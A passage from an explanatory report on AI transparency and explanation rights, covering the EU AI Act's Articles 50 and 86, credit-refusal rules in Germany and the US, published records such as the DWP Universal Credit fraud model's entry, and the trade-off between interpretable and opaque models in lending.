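| 86 | Deployer informs affected person on request | What role the AI system played and the main elements of the decision | 2 August 2026 under Article 113, with doubts described below |

Article 13 helps the applicant only indirectly. The provider must design the system so that deployers can interpret its output and use it appropriately, and must supply instructions that cover its accuracy, foreseeable risks and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups. Without this information, a bank that bought its software could not tell a clerk when to distrust an estimate. High-risk systems built into products such as medical devices have until 2 August 2028 to comply.

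According to *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Goodwin, Article 50 requires that people be told when they are talking to a chatbot, unless this is obvious. This applies whatever the system's risk category. Providers must also mark synthetic images, sound, video and text so that software can detect them. For generators already on the market before 2 August 2026, this duty began on 2 December 2026. Deployers must disclose deepfakes and the use of emotion recognition. Content from before 2 August does not need to be labelled retroactively, according to the law firm Reed Smith.

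If the loan applicant had chatted with the bank's virtual assistant, Article 50 would entitle her to know that it was a machine, but not to be told about the program that calculated 12% in the background. A company can therefore comply fully with the Act's best-known transparency rule without telling anyone why it refused them.

Article 86 does concern the refusal. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, the deployer must give an affected person "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" in the procedure and of "the main elements of the decision taken". This duty applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. Article 86 comes closer to requiring a clear decision process than the GDPR does, because the bank has to explain how the estimate and the clerk's judgement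 together led to the refusal.

The European Parliament added the article late in the negotiations, and neither the Commission's draft nor the Council's position contained anything like it. Wendehorst and Dorffner call it the only right, strictly speaking, that the Act gives affected persons. They argue that it must reach further than Article 22 of the GDPR, since otherwise it would have no effect. On their reading, it applies whenever a high-risk system's output can materially influence a decision, even if a person makes the final choice. The Act's preamble is narrower and refers to decisions based mainly on the output. A bank could therefore argue that the right doesn't apply because its clerk decided mainly on other grounds.

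The right also does not cover safety components of critical infrastructure. It does not apply where a provider can show that its system, although listed in Annex III, does not materially influence decisions and so is not high-risk. Wendehorst and Dorffner, however, would not let a deployer avoid the duty to explain by claiming that it used a high-risk system only for minor preparatory work. Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide such a right, so if the GDPR entitles the applicant to an explanation, she has to rely on the GDPR.

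### Whether Article 86 already applies

Going by the Act's own calendar, Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026. The amended Article 113, reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*, sets that date for the whole Act apart from listed exceptions. The exception for high-risk systems changes the date only for Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Section 4 of Chapter IX, and no exception mentions it. The amendment therefore left its date unchanged, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* also gives 2 August 2026.

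Several official and semi-official summaries give a different impression. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* describes "the rules on high-risk AI systems" as postponed to 2 December 2027, which a reader would naturally take to include Article 86. BEUC's *EU adopts the AI Omnibus* warns that consumers may face AI in hiring, credit and insurance for several more years without the protections they expected from August 2026. *Digital Omnibus AI*, a guide by the German law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, advises against this shorthand and tells companies to check the date for each obligation.

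The date does not settle the matter, because Article 86 covers only high-risk systems. Article 6 determines which systems are high-risk, and it is in Section 1 of Chapter III, which does not apply until December 2027. A bank could argue that until then no system is legally high-risk, so nobody owes an explanation under Article 86. An applicant could answer that Article 86 refers directly to Annex III, which lists credit scoring.

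Article 111(2) also complicates the applicant's answer. Under the amended text on EUR-Lex, the EU's official law database, if a high-risk system went into service before the high-risk rules begin to apply, the Regulation applies to its operators only if the system's design changes significantly from that date on. Every lending system in use today went into service before that date, which is in December 2027. If the bank's system is not yet high-risk, Article 86 does not cover it, and if it is, Article 111(2) seems to exempt the bank. Read literally, the exemption could continue after 2027 for as long as the bank makes no significant design changes. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

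There is a good objection to reading Article 111(2) literally, as exempting operators of existing high-risk systems from the entire Act. Emotion recognition systems are also on the Annex III list, and Article 50 requires their deployers to inform people from 2 August 2026. Under the literal reading, hardly any deployer of these systems would have to follow that rule, which lawyers describe as already in force. The exemption makes more sense if it covers only the special duties for high-risk systems, which is how SRD Rechtsanwälte describe it. Article 86 might then bind the bank now, unless a court counts it among those duties.

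That result would be awkward for deployers. They would have to explain a purchased system more than a year before Article 13 requires the provider to tell them how to interpret it. A person refused a loan in December 2026 can cite Article 86 and has a reasonable case, but she should rely on the GDPR as well. A bank that waits until December 2027 to prepare an answer takes a legal risk.

### How much BEUC thinks Article 86 requires

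Article 86 does not define a "clear and meaningful" explanation. BEUC borrows a definition from the Dun & Bradstreet ruling because the court interpreted the same word, "meaningful", and worked out what the right covers from its purpose. BEUC sees the purpose of Article 86 as letting people complain. The Act allows anyone to complain to a market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces it, but someone who knows nothing about how a company used its system has nothing to put in the complaint.

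BEUC concludes that an explanation should cover the purpose of the AI system, the types of data and the specific data it used, and how these led to the outcome. It should also let people recognise violations, for example if the company trained the system on biased data, never validated it properly or had no effective human oversight. If a bank believes it owes no explanation, BEUC wants it to say so within a short, fixed time and give reasons. BEUC also wants deployers to explain significant decisions without waiting for a request.

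Borrowing the standard from another EU law is the most convincing part of the argument, since it would be odd for "meaningful" to require a faithful and intelligible explanation in one law but not in the other. The text offers little support for giving explanations without a request, because it gives people a right to "obtain" them and so leaves it to them to ask. The demand for evidence of bias or poor validation also goes well beyond the "main elements" of a decision. A bank might not know how its supplier validated the model, and few applicants could judge the evidence if they had it. An auditor or the market surveillance authority could make much better use of it.

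BEUC presents these points as recommendations for official guidelines and would consider changing the law if guidelines prove too weak. According to IAPP's *A view from Brussels*, the European Commission and the EU's data protection authorities were still preparing joint guidelines in June 2026 on how the GDPR and the AI Act fit together, with a final version possible by the end of the year. Austria's social affairs ministry has already commissioned a manual from the Research Institute - Digital Human Rights Center that shows businesses how to answer an Article 86 request.

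### Refused credit in Germany and the United States

A loan applicant in the EU may be able to get an explanation without relying on Article 86 of the AI Act. The revised Consumer Credit Directive, which applies through national laws from 20 November 2026, covers cases where a lender's assessment "involves" automated processing of personal data. The applicant can then demand that a person at the lender explain the assessment clearly, listen to the applicant's view and review the decision. This right applies even if an employee also looked at the file, because the automated processing need not be the sole basis for the assessment.

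Germany also planned a rule for scores themselves. After the SCHUFA ruling of 2023 raised doubts about section 31 of the Federal Data Protection Act (BDSG), the existing provision on scoring, the government proposed a new section 37a in February 2024. It would have barred scoring companies from using people's names, addresses, social media data or bank account payments. People could have asked for the data behind their score, the criteria that influenced it most, and their relative weight.

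That bill lapsed when the German parliament's term ended early in 2025. At least part of the idea seems to have survived. Schaaf reports that, from 20 November 2026, SCHUFA must disclose what influences its score most, a requirement that closely matches the proposed wording. The Consumer Credit Directive began to apply on the same date. This does not show that the proposed bans on particular kinds of data also became law.

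The United States took a simpler approach decades earlier. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender must generally notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses, it must give her the specific principal reasons or tell her that she can request them. The lender cannot just say that she failed to reach the required score or did not meet its internal standards. According to the official commentary, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help her.

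This duty applies whether a computer, a clerk or both made the decision, so American applicants avoid most of the disputes over Articles 22 and 86. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which is responsible for the rule, said that a lender cannot use the complexity of its algorithm as an excuse. A year later it added that a lender may not pick the closest reason from the official sample form if the real reason was different. The bureau withdrew dozens of guidance documents in 2025, but the duty to give specific reasons does not depend on them because Congress wrote it into the Act.

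An American bank could comply with Regulation B by writing to the applicant that it refused her because of two late payments in the past year. She would get this reason sooner than most Europeans get theirs, and in words she could understand. The bank would not have to tell her how much the payments counted, that the estimate for her was 12%, or that its limit was 10%. If the late payments were someone else's, she could dispute them with the credit agency that reported them, but the Equal Credit Opportunity Act would not require the bank to have a person reconsider her application.

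## Publishing information about the system

A refusal letter covers only one applicant's case. The bank's error rates, the age of its data and the choice of the 10% limit are the same for every customer, so the bank can publish them once in a transparency record. According to Mittelstadt's *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, such documents answer questions about how people designed and tested a system and how they govern it.

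Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed in 2018 that every dataset come with a datasheet, like the ones manufacturers supply with electronic components. The datasheet describes why the data was collected, what is missing from it, how it was cleaned and who maintains it. A year later Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card, a short document on what a trained model is for and how well it performs. They wanted the card to give separate results for different groups of people, because a model that is right 95% of the time overall may do much worse for older women. AI laboratories now publish system cards, which cover a model together with its safeguards and report the laboratory's pre-release tests for dangerous abilities. OpenAI published one for its image generator DALL·E 2 in 2022. The laboratory usually chooses which tests to report.

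### What to put in a record

The current checklist is ISO/IEC 12792, *Transparency taxonomy of AI systems* (2025). It arranges information on four levels: the system's social and environmental context, the system itself, the model and the datasets. The table uses invented figures to show how the bank could fill in the most important parts.

| Part of the record | What the bank could write | Level in ISO/IEC 12792 |
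|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Estimates the risk that an applicant for a consumer loan of up to €20,000 will fail to repay. Not for mortgages. | System |
| Data | 60,000 loans that the bank granted fifteen years ago. Nothing on people it refused. | Dataset |
| Performance by group | Among borrowers with an estimate of 8%, 8 in 100 failed to repay. Among those under 30, only 5 in 100 did. | System and model |
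| Known limits | The bank cannot tell how many refused applicants would have repaid. It sometimes confuses people with the same name. | System and dataset |
| Responsible people | The head of consumer lending set the 10% limit. Her office answers questions at a published address. | System |
| Changes over time | The date of each new version, the reason for it and the new error rates | System and dataset |

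The figure for people under 30 shows that the system overstates their risk, which no refusal letter could reveal. The entry on refused applicants matters because the bank can only learn whether people repay if it lends to them, so its error rates leave out everyone it turned away.

The entries need numbers that readers can check. If the bank wrote only that it "regularly monitors the model for fairness", readers would have nothing to verify. The bank should also give a reason for each gap, so that readers can tell whether it withheld a figure or never measured it. ISO/IEC does not expect every heading to apply to every system, and it lets an organisation weigh the costs and benefits of each disclosure.

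If the bank built its system on another company's general-purpose model, it could refer to that company's documentation for the model and write its own entries on the system's purpose and use. This saves work only if the company has published useful documentation.

### A British benefit-fraud model

Amsterdam and Helsinki opened public registers of their algorithms in 2020. The UK government published a common template for such records, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS), in November 2021.

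One ATRS record concerns Universal Credit, the main British benefit for people who are out of work or on a low income. New claimants can ask for an advance while they wait for their first payment, and repay it later. Since 2021 the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has used a machine-learning model to pick out requests that may be fraudulent. DWP published the record, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, on 16 December 2025.

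| Topic | What a reader can learn | What a reader cannot learn |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The model estimates the probability that a request is fraudulent, so that staff can check the riskiest ones before payment | How many requests the model scores |
| Human part | An employee decides every flagged case without seeing the score or knowing that the model flagged it | What training the employee has |
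| Data | The model uses details of the claim and learned from the outcomes of past requests | Which details count, how much data there was, and how the department collected and cleaned it |
| Performance | The model is about three times as good at finding fraud as a control sample | How many flagged requests staff go on to approve |
| Known limits | The department has "minimal concerns" about unfair treatment | What the specific risks are |
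| Responsible people | The head of the department's Integrated Risk and Intelligence Service | Whom to contact, since that field is empty |
| Changes | The department retrains the model if performance drops or disparities appear | The version number, and when it last retrained the model |

The department withheld 17 fields under section 31 of the Freedom of Information Act, which protects information whose release could hamper the prevention or detection of crime. One of these fields is the model's name, which also appears in the record's title.

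The record links to DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), a fairness assessment from July 2025 that reports performance by group as ratios rather than rates. A ratio of 2.80 in the third column below means that the model flagged requests from people aged 55 to 65 at 2.8 times the rate for people aged 35 to 44. The last column compares the share of flagged requests that staff then refused.

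| Group | Comparison group | How often the model flags a request | How often staff refuse a flagged request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |

The model flags people aged 55 to 65 more often than people aged 35 to 44, and staff refuse a smaller share of those flagged. So the older group faces checks that end in approval at least 2.8 times as often, whatever the rates behind these ratios are.

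The department's reading of the ratios is less convincing. It counts a result as good if both ratios are above 1 or both are below 1, and by this test the model works well for couples. If single claimants and couples made the same number of requests, the model would flag 83 from couples for every 100 it flagged from single claimants. If staff refused 50 of the 100, they would refuse only about 10 of the 83. Researchers who study police searches usually treat such a low success rate as a warning that officers search one group on weaker grounds. By that standard, the result for couples needs more explanation than the result for non-UK nationals, which the department singled out. Refusals are also an imperfect measure of fraud, because staff can make mistakes.

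The headline performance figure is also hard to interpret. DWP says the comparison sample combines high-risk and low-risk requests "in equal proportions". If that meant half and half, the model could be at most twice as good as the sample, because half of the sample would be requests the model rated high-risk. Yet the department reports 2.9 times. It may instead have drawn the same fraction of each group, but its description does not make this clear.

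The fairness assessment acknowledged that the model was "not working as effectively as we would expect" for some age groups, and the department promised to retrain it. Five months later, the ATRS record repeated the phrase about minimal concerns and left out both the finding and the promise. It also mentioned "measurable savings" without giving an amount. Trendall (2026), in *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, found a letter to Parliament that put the savings at less than £5 million over three years, from about 7,000 refused requests. The department did not tell him whether the model had cost more than that.

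### How much governments and companies disclose

For years the British register was almost empty. The government announced in February 2024 that central departments would have to publish records, but the international Open Government Partnership still counted only 59 and observed that a mandate alone does not bring immediate action. Trendall reports that there were 125 records by April 2026, only nine of them published before 2025. Tesseract Academy's *Algorithmic Transparency Corpus* has since collected 136 from 73 public bodies.

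Government Digital Service's *Working in the open* reports that by the end of 2025 departments had published records for all the tools they had identified as in scope by March of that year. It calls this "a full picture" of central government services, which is too generous because the count depends on departments finding their own tools, leaves out the many public bodies attached to those departments, and includes the benefit-fraud record despite its 17 gaps. Some records are more informative. DESNZ's *Warm Homes Local Grant*, about a tool that checks who qualifies for home energy improvements, gives a contact address and names the company that helped build the tool.

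The most detailed evidence on companies comes from the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which covers developers of large general-purpose models. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. Of these, 34 concern what went into the model, such as data, labour and computing power, 30 concern the model and its release, and 36 concern its later use. On one indicator, no company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlaps with its test questions, which matters because a model can do well on questions it has already seen.

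The researchers asked companies to write their own reports, and seven did. For the other six, the researchers gathered public information, using an AI agent to help search.

Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports an average score of about 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the index's highest score to date, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Publishing a model's weights, the numbers that define it, did not guarantee a good score, since DeepSeek and Alibaba both do this and scored 32 and 26. Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI earned no points for information about the model itself, such as its size and architecture. A bank that builds on one of these models would have little information about it to cite in its own record.

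The average rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell in 2025. Changes in the method explain part of both the rise and the fall. In 2024 companies could submit new information for the first time, and in 2025 the researchers rewrote the indicators and made several of them stricter. But some of the decline in transparency is real. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025, and the share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% to 30%.

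The index also gives every indicator the same weight, so a company gets as much credit for disclosing its water use as for reporting its risk tests. A high score shows that a company disclosed a lot, not that the disclosures are true.

### Reasons for keeping information secret

Companies mostly cite trade secrets as their reason for not disclosing information. A rival could copy the bank's formula if it were public, and ISO/IEC accepts proprietary code and contractual duties as grounds for nondisclosure. But a rival gains little from knowing how often the bank overestimates the risk of people under 30. IBM's 95 points are also some evidence that a company can disclose nearly everything the index covers and still compete. This evidence is weaker for the leading laboratories, whose training methods rivals have more reason to copy. IBM also sells mainly to other businesses, and Wan and colleagues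 found that such companies disclose considerably more than those selling to consumers.

Privacy rarely prevents a deployer from publishing results for large groups, but to measure results by ethnicity or disability, it must first know who belongs to which group. The DWP asks claimants about these characteristics but does not make them answer, and fewer than 70% of those flagged by the model gave a usable answer. It therefore measured results by age but by no other characteristic protected by equality law. Amnesty International, in evidence that Trendall quotes, warned that the department may have created systems that are "untestable for discrimination". Making the questions compulsory would intrude on claimants, but a deployer could ask a voluntary sample or let an independent body link the data.

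The case for secrecy is strongest for security measures. If the DWP published which software protects its databases, attackers could look up known weaknesses. Jake Hurfurt, who went to court to obtain the department's internal risk assessments, agreed that it should withhold such details.

Hurfurt's case depended on a more contested argument, that people will adapt their behaviour to what they learn. In the First-tier Tribunal's *Jake Hurfurt v Information Commissioner & Anor* (2026), the department gave two examples of large benefit frauds. One gang had used stolen identities, and the other had used fake documents to claim £53.9 million, resubmitting rejected claims until someone approved them. The judges noted that nothing suggested either gang had used knowledge of how the department processes data. They still ruled against disclosure, partly because of evidence they heard in private and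 partly because they considered it common sense that a thief avoids places with cameras.

Colombia offers better evidence for this effect. Adriana Camacho and Emily Conover showed in 2011 that poverty scores there began to bunch just below the cut-off for benefits around the time local officials learned the formula. The scores relied on answers about a household's circumstances, which someone could misreport. The SCHUFA score is harder to manipulate, because nobody can invent a bank account from 22 years ago, and a person who responds to the table by paying her bills has done what lenders want. A deployer should therefore check whether people can easily fake each criterion. Even when it has to hide the criteria, it can usually publish error rates and responsibilities.

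The tribunal case also shows that organisations withhold more than they need to. The department released further material during the hearing, including risk scores, and by the end had disclosed most of its assessment of the advances model. Hurfurt could use the Freedom of Information Act to make a judge look at the rest. Trendall quotes Caroline Selman of the Public Law Project, a legal charity, who points out that the ATRS uses the Act's exemptions but gives people no similar way to complain.

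The usual compromise is to show sensitive information only to an auditor or regulator. The tribunal took this view when it cited the Information Commissioner and the National Audit Office as the bodies that hold the department to account. What the public learns then depends largely on what the auditor discloses. The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which protects the rights of EU citizens in the UK, examined the advances model and saw classified information. Its *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) reports that nationality "or similar" is not a risk factor in the model and that effective safeguards are in place.

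That does not explain why the model flagged non-UK nationals 2.27 times as often as UK nationals. A model that never sees nationality can still use details correlated with it, such as a short history of claims. The IMA may have checked for this, but its public summary does not mention such a test. An auditor could publish its tests and their results without revealing the criteria, which would give the public evidence as well as the auditor's assurance.

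Disclosure also takes staff time. Solicitors Journal's *Lotz v Information Commissioner* describes a 2026 ruling on another Universal Credit algorithm. The tribunal found that the DWP did hold more information, but that retrieving it would exceed the legal cost limit. Selman suggests that, while developing a tool, public bodies work out what they can publish. That would probably take less time than searching old files years later, and it would stop poor record-keeping from becoming a reason for secrecy.

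### Who can act on a published record

Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford argued in 2018 that seeing inside a system is not the same as controlling it. If readers have no power over an organisation, it can publish its faults without fixing them. Disclosure may even do harm by leaving oversight to individuals who lack the time and skill for it, or by burying important facts among unimportant ones.

The history of the advances model partly supports them. Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reported that the Public Law Project, a charity, obtained an earlier fairness analysis through a freedom of information request. The charity also gave evidence to Parliament's Public Accounts Committee, which examines government spending. According to Public Law Project's *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems says committee*, the committee concluded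 that the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) had "not yet done enough to understand the impact of machine learning", and the department then agreed to publish its analysis of bias. In July 2026 the department also sent the committee an assessment of how effective the model is.

Disclosure did lead to a change here, but it took a charity with legal expertise and a committee that could demand answers from the department. A 60-year-old whose advance was delayed by an unfounded flag had neither. She could have appealed if the department had refused her request, but the employee who handled it could not have told her that a model had flagged it.

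## Choosing between a readable model and an opaque one

The department deliberately hid the flag from its employee, but a bank clerk can be unable to explain an estimate even when the bank hides nothing, if the model is too complex for anyone to follow. The bank determines whether its clerks can explain estimates when it chooses the model, long before it writes a refusal letter. A points table like SCHUFA's twelve criteria leaves little to explain, but with an opaque model the bank must produce explanations and check that they match how the model reached its estimates.

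### How to read an interpretable model

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, by the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018), shows a scorecard, a table of points that estimates the risk of a new arrest within three years of release from prison. It has five lines. For example, being 18 to 24 years old adds a point, having two or more earlier arrests adds another, and being 40 or older subtracts one. A 22-year-old with two earlier arrests, neither of them for breaking a local ordinance, has 2 points, which corresponds to a risk of 73.1%. A 45-year-old with no record has −1 point, which corresponds to a risk of 11.9%. Each extra point multiplies the odds of an arrest by about 2.7. A learning algorithm chose the facts and the points, although a probation officer might have drawn up something similar by hand.

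A decision tree is a series of questions in which each answer determines the next question. A person reads it by following one path from the top to a prediction. A rule list is even simpler. Rudin's example predicts a new arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences, and no arrest for everyone else.

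The algorithm keeps such a list short by minimising the share of wrong predictions plus a penalty for every rule. With a penalty of 0.01, it adds a rule only if the rule removes at least 100 errors per 10,000 cases. Older methods, which pick one condition at a time, can produce trees too large to read. Rudin warns that they may use 200 conditions where five would be just as accurate.

A generalised additive model has a curve for each input instead of points. For a loan, it might look like this:

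log-odds of default = base value + f₁(income) + f₂(debts) + f₃(late payments)

The odds are the chance of default divided by the chance of repayment, and the log-odds are their logarithm. The loan applicant's two late payments raised her estimated chance of default from 6% to 12%, so the late-payments curve is 0.76 log-odds higher at two than at zero. For someone already at 30%, the same 0.76 would raise the estimate to 48%. People can easily see the shape of the curve, but they need to convert its values to know the effect in per cent.

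An explainable boosting machine (EBM) is an additive model that builds its curves from many tiny decision trees. It can also include charts for pairs of inputs. A clerk could not work through 40 such curves by hand, so in Lipton's terms an EBM is decomposable rather than simulatable. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) classifies it the same way.

Analysts can still use the curves to find mistakes. Rich Caruana and colleagues reported in 2015 that a model of this kind had linked asthma to a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. The link was real, but only because hospitals had given asthma patients more intensive care. A hospital that sent these patients home based on the model's predictions would have put them in danger.

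### Rudin's argument against explaining opaque models

Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models, because an after-the-fact explanation of an opaque model "must be wrong" somewhere. She uses "explanation" to mean a simpler model that imitates the opaque one. If the imitation always matched the original, a bank could discard the original and use the imitation. If the bank needs both, they must differ for at least one applicant. If they agree 90% of the time, a tenth of the explanations are incorrect, and an applicant can't tell whether hers is one of them.

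Even a close imitation of a model can give the wrong reasons for its predictions. Suppose a model predicts arrests from age and criminal record but not from race. Both inputs are correlated with race in the American data Rudin has studied, so an imitation could use race to predict the model's output. A defendant would then hear that the model predicted his arrest because he is black, even though the model did not use race.

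The argument is sound for explanations that imitate the model, but some explanations don't. The bank can run an opaque model twice, with and without the applicant's late payments, and truthfully report that the estimate drops from 12% to 6% without them. This result is exactly right for her, though it doesn't show how the model treats other people.

Rudin replies that such counterfactual explanations are generally not enough, because people often have to combine an estimate with facts missing from the data. Her example is COMPAS, a proprietary risk score that American courts use in parole and bail decisions. It leaves out the seriousness of the current crime, so judges have to account for it themselves, and many may not know that they need to. They could see the omission on a scorecard.

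COMPAS also needs more than 130 entries. If staff mistype 1% of them, about 73% of the forms will contain at least one error, compared with 5% for a form with five entries. This is a good reason to prefer short forms, but it has little to do with opacity. An opaque model can have few inputs, and Rudin notes that COMPAS would be interpretable if its owner published it.

She proposes two possible laws. The stricter one would ban an opaque model from certain high-stakes decisions if an equally accurate interpretable model exists. The milder one would require organisations that introduce opaque models to report how accurate interpretable ones are. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) discusses a version in which the deployer must prove that no interpretable model comes close in accuracy, and predicts that deployers would then rarely, if ever, use opaque models for such decisions.

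### The case for an opaque model

If an opaque model makes fewer mistakes than a readable one, insisting on the readable one harms the people it gets wrong. An applicant wrongly refused a loan would rather have the loan than a clear reason for the refusal. This objection is most serious in medicine, where a missed tumour can kill. A scan consists of millions of brightness values that mean nothing individually, so a scorecard has nothing to give points for. Rudin accepts that deep learning, which uses large neural networks, has brought major gains in accuracy on images, but she thinks designers can make even these networks partly readable.

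High test accuracy can also be misleading. Rudin describes a neural network that had picked up on the word "portable" in X-ray images, which indicated the type of equipment rather than the patient's condition. A hospital with different equipment might get much worse results. This is a reason to test any model, readable or opaque, where it will be used.

Readable models often take more work as well. Billa and colleagues found that models took significantly longer to train with methods designed to keep them small. Rudin acknowledges that many organisations have no analysts with the skills to build a good readable model, but argues that analysts' time costs less than a flawed model in a high-stakes decision. Her argument is convincing for a bank with a million customers, but less so for a small housing office.

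### How much accuracy a readable model costs

Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and readability necessarily conflict. In her work predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Being able to read the models helped the team correct the data, which improved the predictions significantly. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites an older finding by the statistician David Hand that simple models often achieve more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones. The remaining 10% can still matter. If a complex model is right 20 percentage points more often than guessing, losing a tenth of that gain means 200 more errors per 10,000 decisions.

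*TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) compared 16 types of model on 51 tabular datasets. The table below shows the best result for each type of model on seven of those datasets. For the first five datasets, the figure is the AUC. In the credit tasks, this is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen person who paid. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. For the last two datasets, the figure is a typical error, so lower is better.

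| What the models predict | Linear model | EBM | Best opaque model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious payment problems (GiveMeSomeCredit) | 0.841 | 0.865 | 0.867 |
| Default on a credit card | 0.745 | 0.784 | 0.788 |
| Diabetes | 0.832 | 0.840 | 0.844 |
| Whether a data scientist will change jobs | 0.796 | 0.801 | 0.805 |
| Approval of Amazon employees' access requests | 0.851 | 0.842 | 0.883 |
| Noise from a wing section, in decibels | 4.74 | 1.94 | 1.07 |
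| Price of a diamond, in dollars | 1,143 | 612 | 510 |

On the two credit tasks, the EBM closes about nine tenths of the gap between the linear model and the best opaque one. Most of the apparent loss of accuracy from choosing a readable model there comes from using straight lines, and a bank can avoid it by using curves. The EBM does much worse on the access requests, where the inputs are codes for things such as managers and departments and the outcome depends on their combination. Wing noise likewise depends on how speed, angle and frequency act together. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) explains that additive models generally lose accuracy when the outcome depends mainly on complex interactions between inputs.

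The EBM looks worse when we count wins than when we look at these margins. Erickson and colleagues also give the models chess-style ratings, which imply that the leading neural network would beat the EBM on about five datasets in six. On the credit tasks, however, even the best opaque model beats the EBM by only 0.002 on one and 0.004 on the other. Each score also comes from averaging several models of the same type, so a single EBM that people could read might do slightly worse.

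Neural networks that specialise in tables have improved quickly. One of them, TabPFN, was trained on artificial tables and can estimate the outcomes of a bank's new cases from its past ones without further training. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) reports an average score of 0.854 for TabPFN on 49 datasets, against 0.828 for XGBoost, a widely used opaque method. A readable model that matches XGBoost may therefore still score lower than TabPFN.

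The most relevant results for the bank come from *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026), which tested 33 methods on 14 datasets of loan defaults. TabPFN-3, the latest version of TabPFN, had an average AUC of 0.764, compared with 0.750 for the best older method and 0.715 for logistic regression, the linear model that banks commonly use as a reference. TabPFN-3 was right in 72.7% of cases and logistic regression in 66.7%, so TabPFN-3 made about 600 fewer errors per 10,000 decisions.

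That is a large gap, but Baesens and colleagues did not include an EBM. If an EBM closed nine tenths of this gap too, about 60 errors would remain. This is a rough guess, since AUC and error counts need not change in proportion, but it shows how much the result depends on which readable model the bank tries.

The gap was also smaller when there were few defaults to learn from. TabPFN-3 led logistic regression by 0.067 when 15% of borrowers defaulted, but by 0.029 when 0.25% did. TabPFN-3 also underestimated the overall default rate on all 14 datasets, by 1.4 percentage points on average. A bank that refuses applicants whose predicted risk of default is above 10% would have to correct for this, or it would lend to people it meant to refuse.

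No readable model is best for every task. Billa and colleagues compared 16 of them on 216 datasets. EBMs did well at predicting amounts, as did symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula. For yes-or-no outcomes, they found no stable ranking, so a bank that has tried only one scorecard has not shown that it needs an opaque model. *XNNTab* (2025) reports that a neural network designed to be readable on tabular data matched opaque models on some datasets and came slightly behind XGBoost on another. Billa and colleagues caution, however, that comparisons published with a new method can unintentionally favour it.

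The accuracy gap between readable and opaque models tends to be small for tables whose columns have a clear meaning and affect the outcome mostly separately, as in much credit data. It is larger where combinations of inputs matter, and usually largest for images, sound and free text.

### When to accept an opaque model

*General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* recommends starting with a simple model, then trying additive ones and measuring what each step gains. The bank should then test its best readable model and its best opaque one on the same recent cases, none of them used to build either model, and apply its actual 10% limit. It should count bad loans and wrong refusals separately, because they harm different people, and compare the results for groups such as applicants under 30. Repeating the test for several periods helps show whether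 the difference is more than chance. To count wrong refusals, the bank would have to lend to a small random sample of people it would normally turn down.

The difference between the two error counts is the opaque model's gain on paper. People can correct some errors before they do harm, though, and a readable model may make this easier. In this invented example, clerks and applicants correct 10% of the scorecard's errors but only 5% of an opaque model's:

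| Model | Errors per 10,000 decisions | Errors people correct | Errors that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scorecard | 1,500 | 150 | 1,350 |
| Opaque model A | 1,440 | 72 | 1,368 |
| Opaque model B | 1,300 | 65 | 1,235 |

Model A makes 60 fewer errors than the scorecard before people make corrections, but leaves 18 more afterwards. Model B makes 200 fewer before corrections and still leaves 115 fewer afterwards. If all errors are equally harmful, the bank should accept an opaque model only if it leaves fewer errors than the scorecard after corrections. The bank has to measure the correction rates itself, because *Interpretable Machine Learning* points out that experiments on how people use readable models have sometimes had surprising results.

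Until the bank has measured how many of each model's errors people correct, a sensible minimum advantage for an opaque model in decisions about loans, jobs and benefits is one percentage point, or 100 fewer errors per 10,000 decisions. If the scorecard makes 1,500 errors, people would have to correct roughly an extra 7% of them to make up the difference. The threshold is a judgement that no study can settle, and it should be lower where errors do more harm. For example, if an opaque model finds ten more cancers per 10,000 scans without causing many more false alarms, few patients would give that up for a model they could read.

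Whichever model it chooses, the bank can publish both error counts in its transparency record, as Rudin's milder law would require. An auditor could then check whether the bank seriously tried to build a good readable model or built a weak one that made the opaque model look necessary.

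## Explaining a single decision and checking the explanation

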